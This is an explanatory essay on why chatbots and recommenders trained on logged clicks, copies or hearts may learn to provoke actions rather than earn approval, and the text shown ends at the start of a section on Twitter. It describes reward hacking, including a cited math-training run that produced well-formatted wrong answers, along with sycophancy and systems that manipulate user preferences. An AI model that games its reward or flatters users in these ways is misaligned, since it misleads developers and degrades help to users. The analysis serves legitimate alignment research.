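# Policies that learn to provoke user actions rather than earn user approval

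## What does a click, a copy or a heart tell us about approval?

Operators of chatbots, search engines and recommender systems log what users do with the outputs, such as clicking a link, copying a paragraph into a document or tapping a heart under a reply. Developers can train the system on these logs to produce more of whatever drew the actions. Doing so assumes that people act on the outputs they approve of, meaning the ones they themselves judge to be good when they see them. But the logs record only actions, and the number of actions also depends on how readily people act, which can change while their opinion of the outputs stays the same.

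### Learning from feedback

A *policy* is a trained system seen as a rule that turns a prompt or situation into an output. A chatbot's policy, for example, takes the conversation so far and writes the next reply. In *reinforcement learning*, the policy produces outputs, each output gets a score (the *reward*), and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. People cannot score every output during training, so developers usually train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the score.

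The usual method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages. In the first, annotators repeatedly choose between two responses, which *WildReward* (2026) describes as the standard practice, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. In the second, the developers train the policy to maximise the reward model's average score, often with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting policy. Because the policy learns only from those scores, it also learns the reward model's errors. An *action-based reward* uses the same two stages but replaces the annotators' choices with recorded user actions.

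### Why developers want implicit feedback

Schnabel, Bennett and Joachims (2018), in *Improving Recommender Systems Beyond the Algorithm*, make the usual distinction between explicit and implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is an assessment such as a star rating or a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback comes from how people use the system, such as where they navigate and how long they stay on an item. The heart under a chatbot's reply is a borderline case because a user taps it to express something, but nobody asked for it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot on hearts and count them as implicit feedback in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*.

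The most obvious attraction of implicit feedback is its low cost. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, call it inexpensive, timely and user-centric, and being user-centric matters as much as the price. An expert who grades search results has to guess what people meant by a query, whereas users act on their own judgement of what they need. Han and colleagues similarly object that the judgements of annotators who follow a developer's guidelines may not match what everyday users want. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026), a study of assistants that guide people through manual tasks, provides some evidence of this gap. Annotators rated transcripts from the user's perspective but still gave lower scores on average than the users had.

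Developers could ask users for feedback, but few answer. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) found thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback on fewer than 2% of the reports that a deployed research assistant wrote. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which followed 372 users of a developer assistant through about 36,000 turns of conversation, also found thumbs far scarcer than signals inferred from what users typed. Asking more insistently has a drawback, because requests for feedback can disrupt the user, as *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) points out. The people who do answer are also a skewed sample. Across the 5,000 rated conversations in the manual-task study, the average rating was 3.44 out of 5, but ratings clustered at 1 and 5, apparently because users mostly rate after a very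 good or very bad experience.

Hearts are even rarer, appearing on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. At Meta's scale, that was still enough for Han and colleagues to assemble a million training examples. They deliberately over-represented messages with hearts, which made up a tenth of the examples.

None of these sources records approval itself. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer by having 1,058 people chat with language models and note their reactions to each reply where the model could not see them. One participant asked for help preparing for a trip and got a standard checklist. In a private note, the participant called it generic and complained that it ignored the conference the trip was for, but the next message just asked for a structured breakdown. Someone reading only the conversation would see a user carrying on with the task, and Jin and colleagues found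 that leading language models also struggled to infer such thoughts from the context.

### Approving and acting

How does approval, which nobody sees, turn into an entry in a log? Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, offer a simple model and use copying as their example. For each pair of a prompt and a response, let Y\* be 1 if the user approves of the response and 0 if not. Let T be 1 if the user is disposed to act, meaning that they would copy a response they approved of. Let Y be 1 if the log records a copy. Then

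Y = Y\* × T

so a copy appears only when the user both approves and is disposed to act. The two variables make four groups.

| Approves (Y\*) | Disposed to act (T) | Copy in the log (Y) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | The user copies a good answer |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | The user would have copied a good answer, but this one is bad |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | The user reads a good answer and moves on |
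| 0 | 0 | 0 | The user dislikes the answer and would not have copied it anyway |

The log records a copy only for the first group, so the other three look identical. Statisticians call such data *positive-unlabeled*, meaning that some cases are known positives and the rest may be positive or negative. A developer who labels all uncopied responses as bad will therefore count satisfied readers as dissatisfied. Han and colleagues label their data this way, with a 1 for a message that received a heart and a 0 for any other.

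The size of the error depends on the kind of conversation. Wang and colleagues contrast factual questions, where satisfied users copy the answer for their notes, with open conversation, where users rarely copy anything even when they are pleased. They offer this as an illustration and did not measure it. Let p be the probability that a user approves of a response, and let e be the *propensity to act*, the probability that a user who approves takes the recorded action. The copy rate is then p × e. As an invented example, suppose p is 80% in both settings, while e is 50% for factual questions and 2% for open conversation. The copy rates are then 40% and 1.6%, so a reward model that treats copying as a measure of approval will score the factual answers 25 times as high, though users approve of both equally.

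By the same numbers, a missing copy is very weak evidence of disapproval. Among responses that nobody copied, the share that users approved of is p(1 − e) / (1 − pe). For the open conversations, this is 79.7%, compared with 80% among all responses.

Real hearts are spread unevenly too. Han and colleagues report that they cluster in recommendations, personal writing and what they call AI bonding, and that users often tap one to close a conversation on a warm note. The counts could mean that people like those replies more, or only that a heart feels more natural at the end of a friendly chat than after a tax question.

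In this model, e depends on both the prompt and the response, so it can differ between two replies to the same question. Users will probably copy three commands more often from a box with a one-tap copy button than from a paragraph, even if they find both replies equally helpful.

### Actions without approval

Wang and colleagues, whose correction method ImplicitRM builds on this equation, list one of its assumptions among their limitations: a copy always means approval. A misclick breaks that assumption. So does someone who copies a wrong answer to show a colleague how wrong it is. Allowing for such cases takes one more quantity, e0, the probability that a user who does *not* approve takes the recorded action anyway. The general formula is

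action rate = p·e + (1 − p)·e0

The first term counts actions by users who approve, and the second counts actions by users who do not. Setting e0 to zero gives back the copy model.

Research on search engines used this form earlier. Joachims and colleagues gave relevant and irrelevant results separate click probabilities. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2020) multiplies both probabilities by the chance that the user looks at the result, and lets both vary with the result's position in the list. The click probability for irrelevant results matters because people trust a search engine to put good results first, so they click on top results even when those are irrelevant.

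Even a small e0 can account for many of the actions when most outputs are poor. Joachims and colleagues simulated users who clicked every relevant result they looked at and 10% of the irrelevant ones. About a third of all clicks landed on irrelevant results. Raising the 10% to 30% increased that share to 59.8%.

The formula rearranges to e0 + p(e − e0). If e and e0 are the same for every output and e is larger than e0, an output with more approval always has a higher action rate, so a developer who picks the outputs with the most actions still picks the most approved ones. Joachims and colleagues prove a similar result for rankings. They show that, after correcting for position and given enough data, constant click noise does not change which ranking system comes out best. Choosing by action rate can fail to select the most approved outputs when e or e0 varies between outputs.

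An experiment by Schnabel and colleagues shows how easily an interface can change the frequency of user actions. The 444 participants with usable data browsed a carousel of films to pick one to watch. To read about a film, they had to click a button in one interface but only hover over the film in the other. The researchers counted a click or a hover of at least two seconds as positive feedback. With hovering, the average number of these actions per session rose from 3.34 to 4.93 when the carousel showed only posters, and from 3.59 to 4.89 when it also showed details such as genre and star rating. The films came from the same pool, and when participants later rated a sample of them, the average rating for each type of interaction, such as a long hover, did not differ significantly between the interfaces. So actions became roughly 35 to 50% more frequent with no sign that people liked the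 films any better. In the formula, e and e0 seem to have risen in about the same proportion while p stayed the same.

### Before and after the user can judge

The likely size of e0 depends heavily on when the user acts. Users normally copy a passage after reading it. They may misjudge it, but they rarely copy a passage they think is useless, so an e0 near zero is a reasonable first approximation. Users click on a headline before they have seen the article, so a click can only show that they expected to approve of it.

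*A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking* (Chapelle and Zhang, 2009) separates perceived relevance, which the user judges from a result's title and summary, from actual relevance, which the user discovers on the page. Each link has a probability *a* of attracting a click from a user who looks at it, and a probability *s* of satisfying a user who has clicked. Its actual relevance is the product of the two. If two links each attract 30% of the people who see them, but one satisfies 80% of its visitors and the other 20%, they have the same click rate but their relevance is 24% and 6%. The model distinguishes such links by what users do next. It assumes that satisfied users stop searching, so a later click on another result means that the first did not satisfy them.

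Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Clicks can be Cheating*, estimated how often clicks lead to signs of satisfaction. In a TikTok dataset of about 1.5 million clicks, 39.44% led to a thumbs-up, a favourite or a viewing to the end. In a set of news clicks, 69.47% led to more than 30 seconds on the article, which they took as a sign of satisfaction. Some of the remaining 60% and 30% of clicks came from users who weren't disappointed. For example, some enjoyed most of a video and left without tapping anything, which is the same silent approval as in the copy model, but after the click. Still, a thumbs-up or a full viewing at least comes after the user has seen some of the content.

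Even when people can judge a text before clicking, a click may not mean they approve of it. Haddad and colleagues use clicks on cited papers as their main measure of success, partly because people who click are more likely to come back. But someone reading a report might click through to a source because the report is interesting or because a claim in it looks doubtful. People also have many reasons for not clicking a link. *What clicks actually mean*, which observed and questioned 56 people as they browsed the news, identified 30 distinct considerations behind clicking or not clicking and concluded that "interest" is too crude a word for them.

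Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on how often users copy its responses, and the copy rate rises by half, from 11% to 16.5%. Before training, approval (p) was 50%, satisfied users copied 20% of the time (e), and dissatisfied users copied 2% of the time (e0). The new rate could mean that the chatbot has become much better, with approval rising to about 81%. Approval could also have stayed at 50% while e rose to 31% or e0 rose to 13%. The chatbot could even have become worse, with approval falling to 40% while e rose to about 38%. The developer sees 16.5% in every case, so the copy rate alone doesn't show which of p, e and e0 changed.

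## Why would training raise the propensity to act instead of approval?

When a developer trains a policy on recorded actions, raising the propensity to act earns as much reward as raising approval by the same proportion, and it is often easier. Copying is the simplest case to work through, because e0 is close to zero. The action rate is then p × e, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

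log(action rate) = log p + log e

Raising either p or e by 10% adds about 0.095 (the natural logarithm of 1.1) to the total. If a change raises one factor and lowers the other, the action rate goes up as long as the gain in one logarithm exceeds the loss in the other.

### More copies from worse answers

Suppose users approve of 60% of a chatbot's answers, and 20% of satisfied users copy the answer (these numbers are invented). Training could lead to either of two new policies. Policy A gives slightly better answers. Policy B formats its answers for copying by putting the main text in a box with a copy button and dropping explanations that don't fit, which disappoints some users.

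| Policy | Approval (p) | Propensity (e) | Copy rate | Change in log p | Change in log e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.120 | | |
| A: better answers | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.132 | +0.095 | 0 |
| B: answers packaged for copying | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.162 | −0.105 | +0.405 |

Out of 1,000 answers, policy A satisfies 660 users and gets 132 copies, while policy B satisfies 540 and gets 162 copies. Compared with the starting policy, A's copy rate is 10% higher and B's is 35% higher, so training on copies favours B, even though B made the answers worse and A did not. B's approval could fall much further without removing this advantage. With e at 0.30, it could fall to 44% before B's copy rate dropped to A's, and to 40% before it dropped to the starting policy's.

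A more accurate reward model would not help. A model that predicted copying perfectly would score B at 0.162 and A at 0.132, because those are the true copy rates. More data would only improve its predictions of which kinds of packaging people copy.

### Why the propensity is often easier to raise

One reason is that the propensity to act has more room to rise than approval. Approval cannot exceed 100%, so a policy that starts at 60% can multiply its copy rate by at most 1.67 through better answers, while a propensity of 20% could rise fivefold. The gap is far wider for rare actions such as the hearts in Meta's chatbot, which appeared on about 0.1% of messages. If users approved of half of those messages, the propensity e was 0.2%. Perfect approval would then only double the number of hearts, while the propensity could in principle rise 500-fold. No chatbot will get a heart from every satisfied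 user, but even a small part of that increase would add more hearts than perfect answers would.

Raising the propensity to act can also incur a smaller penalty for drifting from the starting policy than raising approval does. Developers usually measure this drift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the trained and starting policies give to each output. If the starting policy produces outputs with some property a fraction q of the time, a policy that always produces them has a divergence of at least log(1/q). Suppose the starting policy formats one answer in ten for copying and gets a hard tax question right one time in a thousand. Always formatting for copying then requires a divergence of at least log 10, or about 2.3, while always getting the question right requires at least log 1,000, or about 6.9. The formatting also works for thousands of other prompts,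 while the right answer helps only with that question.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a similar conclusion from economics. They adapt a 1991 model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure. In their version, an AI system divides a limited amount of computation among several dimensions of quality. Some, such as formatting, take little computation to improve, while others, such as factual accuracy, take a lot. Wang and Huang prove that dimensions the reward leaves out get less effort than the designer would choose. They also show that when all dimensions take the same amount of computation to improve, any dimension with more weight in the reward than in the designer's own values gets too much effort. Ease of copying fits that description because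 it has some value to users but counts for much more when the reward is a copy rate.

Approval falls under policy B because of the shared budget: in an answer of limited length, lines used for packaging leave fewer for content. This argument doesn't apply to packaging that takes no space from content. For example, adding a copy button next to an otherwise identical answer raises e without lowering p.

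Training can quickly improve performance on the easy parts of a reward at the expense of a hard one, as one experiment shows, although its reward did not come from user actions. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. The reward was the sum of three scores, for correctness, required format and acceptable length. In one run, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between training steps 35 and 40, while the correctness score fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The policy had learned to write short, well-formatted, wrong answers. Recovery was difficult because the algorithm learns by comparing several answers to the same problem, and once nearly all of them are wrong, few comparisons include a correct answer to reward.

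The effect of this reward depended on the model. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks fell from 55.9% to 37.5%, while format compliance rose from 25.6% to 94.4%. For DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, accuracy rose from 8.5% to 15.9%, so an easy component does not always displace the hard one. The copy rate also differs from this reward because it is a product rather than a sum. A wrong answer in perfect format could score two points out of three, but when e0 is zero, an answer that nobody approves of gets no copies, so rewarding copies can erode approval but cannot eliminate it.

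How much it erodes depends on how p and e vary across the outputs that the policy could produce. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study what happens when someone selects for a high value of a measure that is the sum of a goal and a discrepancy. If both are normally distributed, with variances a and b and covariance c, the goal's share of the selected gain is

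(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The same result applies to copying, at least for modest changes, if we take log p as the goal and log e as the discrepancy. (Majka and El-Mhamdi state it for goals that vary more than the discrepancy, but for normal variables the fraction is the ordinary regression slope, so it also holds when the discrepancy varies more.) Suppose that log e has a standard deviation of 0.3 and log p has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the two are uncorrelated, only 10% of the gain in the log copy rate comes from approval. The share rises to 19% with a correlation of 0.5 and falls to −7% with a correlation of −0.5, which means that selecting for copies lowers approval. The sign changes at a correlation of −1/3, so approval can fall even when the trade-off between good answers and copyable ones is fairly weak.

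Other distributions give worse results. The forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* shows that if the discrepancy is independent of the goal and takes extreme values much more often than the goal does, selecting hard enough leaves the goal no better than with no selection. That result requires a discrepancy with no upper limit, but log e cannot exceed zero. Once every satisfied user copies, only better answers can produce more copies. Rare actions like hearts, however, are very far from that limit.

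### Three routes to a higher propensity

A policy can raise the propensity to act most directly by changing the form of its output. It can offer a numbered list instead of a paragraph, or end by suggesting that the user send the answer to a friend. It can also give users something to copy in an open conversation, where Wang and colleagues expect few copies. If a user mentions a bad week at work, a chatbot rewarded when users copy its output might respond with ready-made sentences to say to their manager. The user may like that about as much as a sympathetic reply but is far more likely to copy it.

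An output can also make users act more readily on whatever they approve of by changing their state, such as their mood, sense of urgency or curiosity. In a small experiment by Jonah Berger, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Do We Share Stories, News, and Information With Others?*, 40 students either sat still or jogged in place for about a minute, then read a neutral news article that they could e-mail to anyone. The joggers were more likely to send it. Both groups read the same article, so the exercise had apparently changed e but not p. However, *Does Physiological Arousal Increase Social Transmission of Information?* reports two replications, with 111 and then 160 students and an updated measure of sharing, and neither found the effect. Both tested arousal from exercise, so they don't show whether emotions provoked by a text make people share it.

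Finally, an output can change whether the system records an action that the user would have taken anyway. Suppose 40% of satisfied users copy an answer, half with the copy button and half by selecting the text, and the system logs only the button. Then e is 20%. If the policy puts every answer in a box where people always use the button, e doubles to 40% although users copy no more often. A policy can also gain by keeping bad results out of the data. The coding company Cursor found this when its model emitted broken tool calls that the training process discarded, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

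### Why this needs no intent

A policy can learn all of this without wanting copies or having any concept of a user. During training it produces many answers, and some happen to end with a copyable summary. Those answers get higher scores on average, so the algorithm makes such summaries slightly more likely. Thousands of these updates are enough to produce the behaviour. Wang and Huang likewise model a system's behaviour *as if* it were maximising something, without making claims about its internal workings.

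In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) trace the problem to developers specifying only the ends a system should achieve, even though they also care about the means. A recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its audience easier to predict, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

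Krueger and colleagues also distinguish three stages that are easy to confuse. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* if the training method would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and experience. It is *pursued* if the trained system actually behaves that way. For copying, the incentive is present as soon as some output raises e by more than it lowers p. It is also easy to reveal, because copying is rewarded in the same interaction, so restricting the learner to immediate reward gives no protection. Changing an audience, by contrast, brings only a delayed gain. In Krueger and colleagues' tests, simple learners that optimised only immediate reward generally did not exploit such gains, but some began to when an outer process repeatedly duplicated the learners that had done best over a longer period. Experiments are needed to determine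 whether a particular policy pursues the incentive, since it may lack the data or the capacity, or may find better answers easier to produce.

### When the propensity channel is harmless

The channel does no harm if e is the same for every output or if e rises and falls with p. People who love an answer may be more likely both to approve of it and to share it. If e is proportional to p, the action rate is proportional to p², so the outputs with the highest action rates are still the ones users approve of most.

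If the highest possible value of e is k times the lowest, the output with the most actions has at least 1/k of the approval of the best available output. When e ranges from 0.20 to 0.30, k is 1.5 and the loss is at most a third, which is why the break-even point against policy A's 66% was 44%. A narrow range therefore limits the damage even if the developer doesn't know which outputs have the higher propensity. For hearts, e may be far below 1% for one reply and several times higher for another, so this bound guarantees very little.

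A higher e with the same p doesn't directly harm users either, and may even be convenient for them. But it misleads a developer who takes the extra copies as a sign of better answers, and it uses up training that could have improved the answers.

### Uneven feedback under a well-aligned objective

*Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?* (Dai, Flanigan and colleagues, 2024) shows that differences in how readily users respond can affect what a system displays even when it is rewarded for approval itself. The paper studies a *multi-armed bandit*, a standard model of learning by trial and error. In each of T rounds, a platform picks one item to show a user. Each item has its own average value to the user, which the platform does not know at first. The platform aims to minimise *regret*, the value that the user loses compared with always seeing the best item, so its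 goal coincides with the user's welfare.

Each item i also has a feedback rate f_i, the probability that showing the item reveals how much the user valued it. When no feedback arrives, the platform treats the score as missing, whereas training on copies counts the absence of a copy as a score of zero. A high f_i lets the platform learn about the item faster but earns the item no reward in itself.

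Dai and colleagues follow two expected counts for each item. The *arm pull count* is the number of times the platform shows the item. The *feedback observation count* is the number of times it receives feedback on the item. They are related by

feedback observation count = f_i × arm pull count

so an item that the platform shows 200 times with a feedback rate of 10% yields 20 observations on average. The question is what happens to the two counts if f_i rises while the item's value to the user stays the same.

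Dai and colleagues give three ways to adapt any good bandit algorithm designed for complete feedback so that it can handle missing feedback. All three keep showing the chosen item for a block of rounds before the original algorithm chooses again, but they set the length of the block differently.

| Length of each block | Times shown, if the feedback rate rises | Observations, if the feedback rate rises |
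|---|---|---|
| The same for every item | About the same | More |
| Until one observation arrives | Fewer or the same | More or the same |
| Longer for items with higher feedback rates | More or about the same | More or about the same |

With equal blocks, each block is long enough that at least one observation almost certainly arrives, and the feedback rate doesn't affect how often the item appears. An algorithm that shows an item until it gets an observation needs ten showings on average at a feedback rate of 10%, but only two at 50%, so it shows the item with the lower rate more often while learning about it. The third method makes block length proportional to 1 + f_i, so an item with a feedback rate of 90% gets blocks about 1.7 times as long as one with a rate of 10%. This method requires the feedback rates in advance.

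Dai and colleagues prove that all three methods retain low regret when each item's values come from a fixed distribution. One method favours items that provoke reactions and another favours items that don't, but a platform that judged them only by whether they eventually find what the user values would have no reason to choose among the three. The choice of method has less effect on the number of observations. Any algorithm with low regret must end up showing the best item nearly all the time, so observations of that item must rise with its feedback rate.

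They also simulated three algorithms on 100 randomly generated problems, each with 100 items and 1,000 rounds. Items with higher feedback rates tended to appear slightly less often, with average correlations between −0.23 and −0.33. The correlation between feedback rate and number of observations was positive, between 0.43 and 0.74. In a separate pair of simulations of one of the algorithms, which differed only in the items' values, a higher feedback rate made an item appear more often in one and less often in the other.

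These effects come from how an algorithm gathers information, whereas the propensity channel comes from what the reward measures, so a platform could fix either problem and still have the other. Dai and colleagues worry mainly about consequences that an individual user's ratings leave out. For example, if a higher feedback rate gets an item shown more often, creators can gain views by making a title more provocative without improving the content. The practical size of the effect is uncertain because the results are theoretical or simulated. The strictest results also concern items other than the best, which a good algorithm gradually stops showing.

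### Preference change and sycophancy

Two other problems can look the same as the propensity channel in a log of actions, but in both of them p rises because the people now using the system approve of more of what they see. One is that the system changes what users want. Krueger and colleagues argue that a system trained on human feedback can improve its score by making people's preferences easier to satisfy, and they simulate this effect for a news recommender. In one of their examples, exposure to a fake news story makes people more inclined to believe it, and so presumably more interested in such stories later. The other problem is that the system changes who its users are, as when an outlet's inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away.

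*Sycophancy* means telling users what they would like to hear, and users can sincerely approve of a wrong answer. Wang and Huang say it arises because human raters struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from an incorrect but pleasing one. The reward then gives too much weight to satisfaction and too little to accuracy. This can happen in ordinary training on annotators' choices, without any clicks or copies. A flattering reply can also make people more willing to tap a heart, which raises p and e together.

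A developer could tell the three causes apart with different checks. If copies have risen only because of a higher propensity to copy, users who say what they think of the answers will report no more approval than before. If preferences have changed, existing users will report more approval, but newcomers with the old preferences won't. If the policy has become sycophantic, newcomers may also report more approval, and only someone who checks the answers will notice that they are worse. Rewarding approval directly would therefore remove the propensity channel but leave the incentives for preference change and sycophancy.

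### Telling gaming from improvement

Before training on copies, a developer would like to know whether the policy will respond by giving better answers or just by presenting them more attractively. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) shows that answering this kind of question requires knowledge of causes. The paper studies *strategic classification*, in which people adapt to a rule that makes decisions about them. Suppose a software company screens job applicants by their contributions to open-source projects, and applicants respond by contributing more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule improves applicants' skill. If good engineers just happen to contribute more, the extra contributions raise applicants' scores without improving their skill. The company's past records may show the same correlation in both cases.

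Miller and colleagues define the improvement a rule produces as people's average skill after they respond to it minus their average skill before. They say a rule encourages improvement if this value is positive and gaming otherwise. Suppose a procedure could take the data and how hard each feature is to change, and either find a rule that produces improvement or report that none exists. Their main theorem shows that such a procedure could also be used to discover causes. Given two variables known to be directly linked, one would ask the procedure for a rule that improves the second when people can change only the first. It would find one exactly when the first variable causes the second. Repeating this for every linked pair would reveal the direction of every cause, which observational data alone generally cannot do. The theorem assumes that people can always improve an outcome by changing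 one of its causes.

For a chatbot, the policy corresponds to the applicant, copies to the score, and approval to the skill. Suppose the logs show that users often copy answers written as numbered steps. The steps may make answers clearer, so that users approve of more of them. They may only make copying easier. Or the starting policy may tend to use steps on questions it answers well. Training on copies can make numbered steps more common in the first two cases, but the added steps raise approval only in the first. The developer can't tell from the logs which case holds, but could find out by showing the same content with and without steps to randomly chosen users and asking them whether the answer was good.

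A reward can work even if it depends on something that does not cause approval. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a rule uses only a feature that has no effect on the outcome, but it still produces improvement because people find it easier to change that feature together with a real cause than to change it alone. Similarly, training a chatbot on how often users copy its answers improves it if writing better answers is the easiest way to get more copies. So knowing that copying does not cause approval is not enough to reject the reward, since the result also depends on what is easy for the policy to change.

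Miller and colleagues showed that designing good incentives involves causal reasoning, but they stress that they did not prove it impossible. Later researchers have found ways to do it under extra assumptions. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes several, including methods that experiment indirectly by changing the rule over time. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) uses people's adaptation as evidence about which features affect the outcome. This method requires seeing the outcome afterwards. An employer can eventually find out how good its new engineers are, but a developer with only copy logs never observes approval, and would have to ask at least some users what they thought of the answers.

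## How far can clickbait and dark patterns move actions without approval?

Publishers, search engines and online sellers have spent years testing which wording or layout makes people act. Some of their experiments changed only the wording or layout and kept the article or offer the same. Any rise in actions in those experiments must come from e or e0, because the article or offer was no better.

### One article under several headlines

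The largest set of such experiments comes from Upworthy, a website founded in 2012 that spread news stories through social media. It was one of the most successful pioneers of clickbait, meaning headlines written to draw clicks, often by holding back what the story is about. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story. They picked the most promising, and the site showed each of these to a random group of visitors and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 experiments that Upworthy ran between January 2013 and April 2015, excluding tests that did not compare different headlines. These experiments included about 54,000 headlines, 205 million displays and 2.8 million clicks.

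One of these stories was about a little girl and five cartoons. A headline ending "But It Still Crushed Me" drew clicks from 1.10% of the visitors who saw it. "1 Little Girl, 5 Cartoons, And 1 Heartbreaking Answer" drew 0.83%, and a wordier headline that called the girl's remarks troubling drew 0.66%. The best headline's click rate was two-thirds higher than the worst's for the same article. In another example, the best headline's rate was more than four times the worst's.

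These gaps are partly luck. The average headline got about 3,800 displays, so a click rate of 0.9% means about 34 clicks, and chance alone typically shifts a count of that size by about six. The winning headline in a test was usually helped by chance, so its advantage will shrink when more people see it.

Pooling thousands of tests removes most of this noise. Robertson and colleagues found that each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, while each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. One negative word would raise the average click rate of 1.39% to about 1.42%, or some 32 more clicks per 100,000 displays. The effect of one word is small, but a headline has about 15 words, and an editor can also change its length, its subject and how much of the story it reveals.

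The effects of particular emotions were harder to predict. Before seeing the main data, Robertson and colleagues predicted that angry, fearful and sad words would all attract clicks. Sad words did, but fearful words reduced clicks and angry words had no clear effect. An editor using the same theory would have written some of the wrong headlines, but could learn which words work from the click counts.

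In these experiments, a visitor "approves" if they would judge the article good after reading it. Because Upworthy assigned headlines at random, the share of such visitors, p, should be about the same for every headline. The experiments therefore isolate the combined effect of e and e0, but not the effect of each. However, a headline that promises too much may make readers think less of the article, which might lower p. Robertson and colleagues had no data on what readers thought, and they caution that a preference for negative headlines doesn't show how people felt while reading them.

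In a correction to *The Upworthy Research Archive*, Matias, Munger and colleagues reported likely problems with random assignment in tests run between June 2013 and January 2014, which make up 22% of the archive. They alerted the seven teams that had published causal research based on it. According to the Upworthy Archive (2024), all seven repeated their analyses without the suspect tests, and no finding changed materially.

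### Which readers the headline brings

Whether extra clicks are a problem depends on who is clicking. Suppose 100,000 people see each of three headlines for the same article, and half of them would like the article if they read it.

| Headline | Clicks from people who would like the article | Clicks from people who would not | Total clicks | Share of clickers who are satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
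| Plain | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 60% |
| Appeals to everyone | 900 | 600 | 1,500 | 60% |
| Misleads | 650 | 850 | 1,500 | 43% |

The second headline raises both e and e0 by half. It brings the article 300 more satisfied readers, which many people would call good editing. The third raises e only from 1.2% to 1.3% but more than doubles e0, from 0.8% to 1.7%. It brings 50 more satisfied readers and 450 more disappointed ones. An Upworthy test would score the second and third headlines the same.

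Telling them apart takes a record of what happens after the click. *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines* (2019) describes how Facebook, which supplied much of the audience for such stories, obtained one. A headline that withholds information can exploit readers' curiosity whether or not the article is any good. Facebook measured how long people spent on a story and treated a quick return as a sign of regret. In November 2013, it began to show such stories less often. Reading time is an imperfect measure, since a short article can answer a question in ten seconds, but it is at least sensitive to a rise in e0. (*Clicks can be Cheating* tries to remove the effect of the headline statistically instead.)

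Search engines have a milder version of the same problem, which Yue, Patel and Roehrig studied at Google in *Beyond Position Bias* (2010). The blog post *Google on presentation bias in search* (2010) explains that they used A/B tests, which show different versions to different users, to see how bold type in a result's title and summary changed its click rate. They wanted to know how far people click on eye-catching results instead of looking for the most relevant ones. Bold type leaves the page behind the link unchanged, so this design also isolates e and e0 together. But if the bold type marks the user's search terms, it can help them spot the right result, and e then rises more than e0.

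Position also affects clicks. According to the blog post, the last result on a page gets far more clicks than one would expect, because people often jump to the bottom instead of reading down the list. The post's author had worked on personalisation at Amazon about ten years earlier. The team there had noticed the same habit in its click data and claimed the bottom of most pages for its own features.

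### Asking for the like

A publisher can also just ask for the action. In December 2017, Facebook announced that it would reduce the reach of posts that goad users into liking, sharing or commenting, a tactic known as engagement bait. Silverman and Huang (2017), in *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook*, give the example "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" They say that publishers used such posts to exploit Facebook's ranking algorithm, which showed posts with more engagement to more people.

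Asking Aries readers to like a post changes little besides their propensity to act. The request adds nothing they could value, but it gives them a reason to tap. A like would otherwise mostly indicate that someone enjoyed the post, but here it indicates that they are an Aries. An Aries who finds the post silly may still answer, so e0 rises along with e. Approval probably falls, since Silverman and Huang report that users had told Facebook they disliked these posts. The announcement gives no figures for how many extra likes the tactic earned, but publishers used it widely enough for Facebook to build a detector, which is indirect evidence that it worked.

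To train the detector, Facebook staff sorted hundreds of thousands of posts into types of bait. Pages that repeatedly used the tactic lost reach on all their posts. The rule made exceptions for people seeking help, advice or recommendations, such as those circulating a report of a missing child or asking for travel tips. The request is the point of such posts, and a reader who shares one probably approves of it. A request for action doesn't by itself show that the action lacks approval, so Facebook had to judge the purpose of the request. It also had to keep widening the rule, which first covered posts in English. Over the next 14 months, Facebook extended it to about 20 other languages, then to comments and finally to speech in videos.

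### What Twitter's users wanted to see

In the cases so far, people wrote the text and knew which action they wanted. Twitter's ranking algorithm is closer to a trained policy. In April 2023, it chose posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether the user would retweet a post, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared its choices with what users said they wanted.

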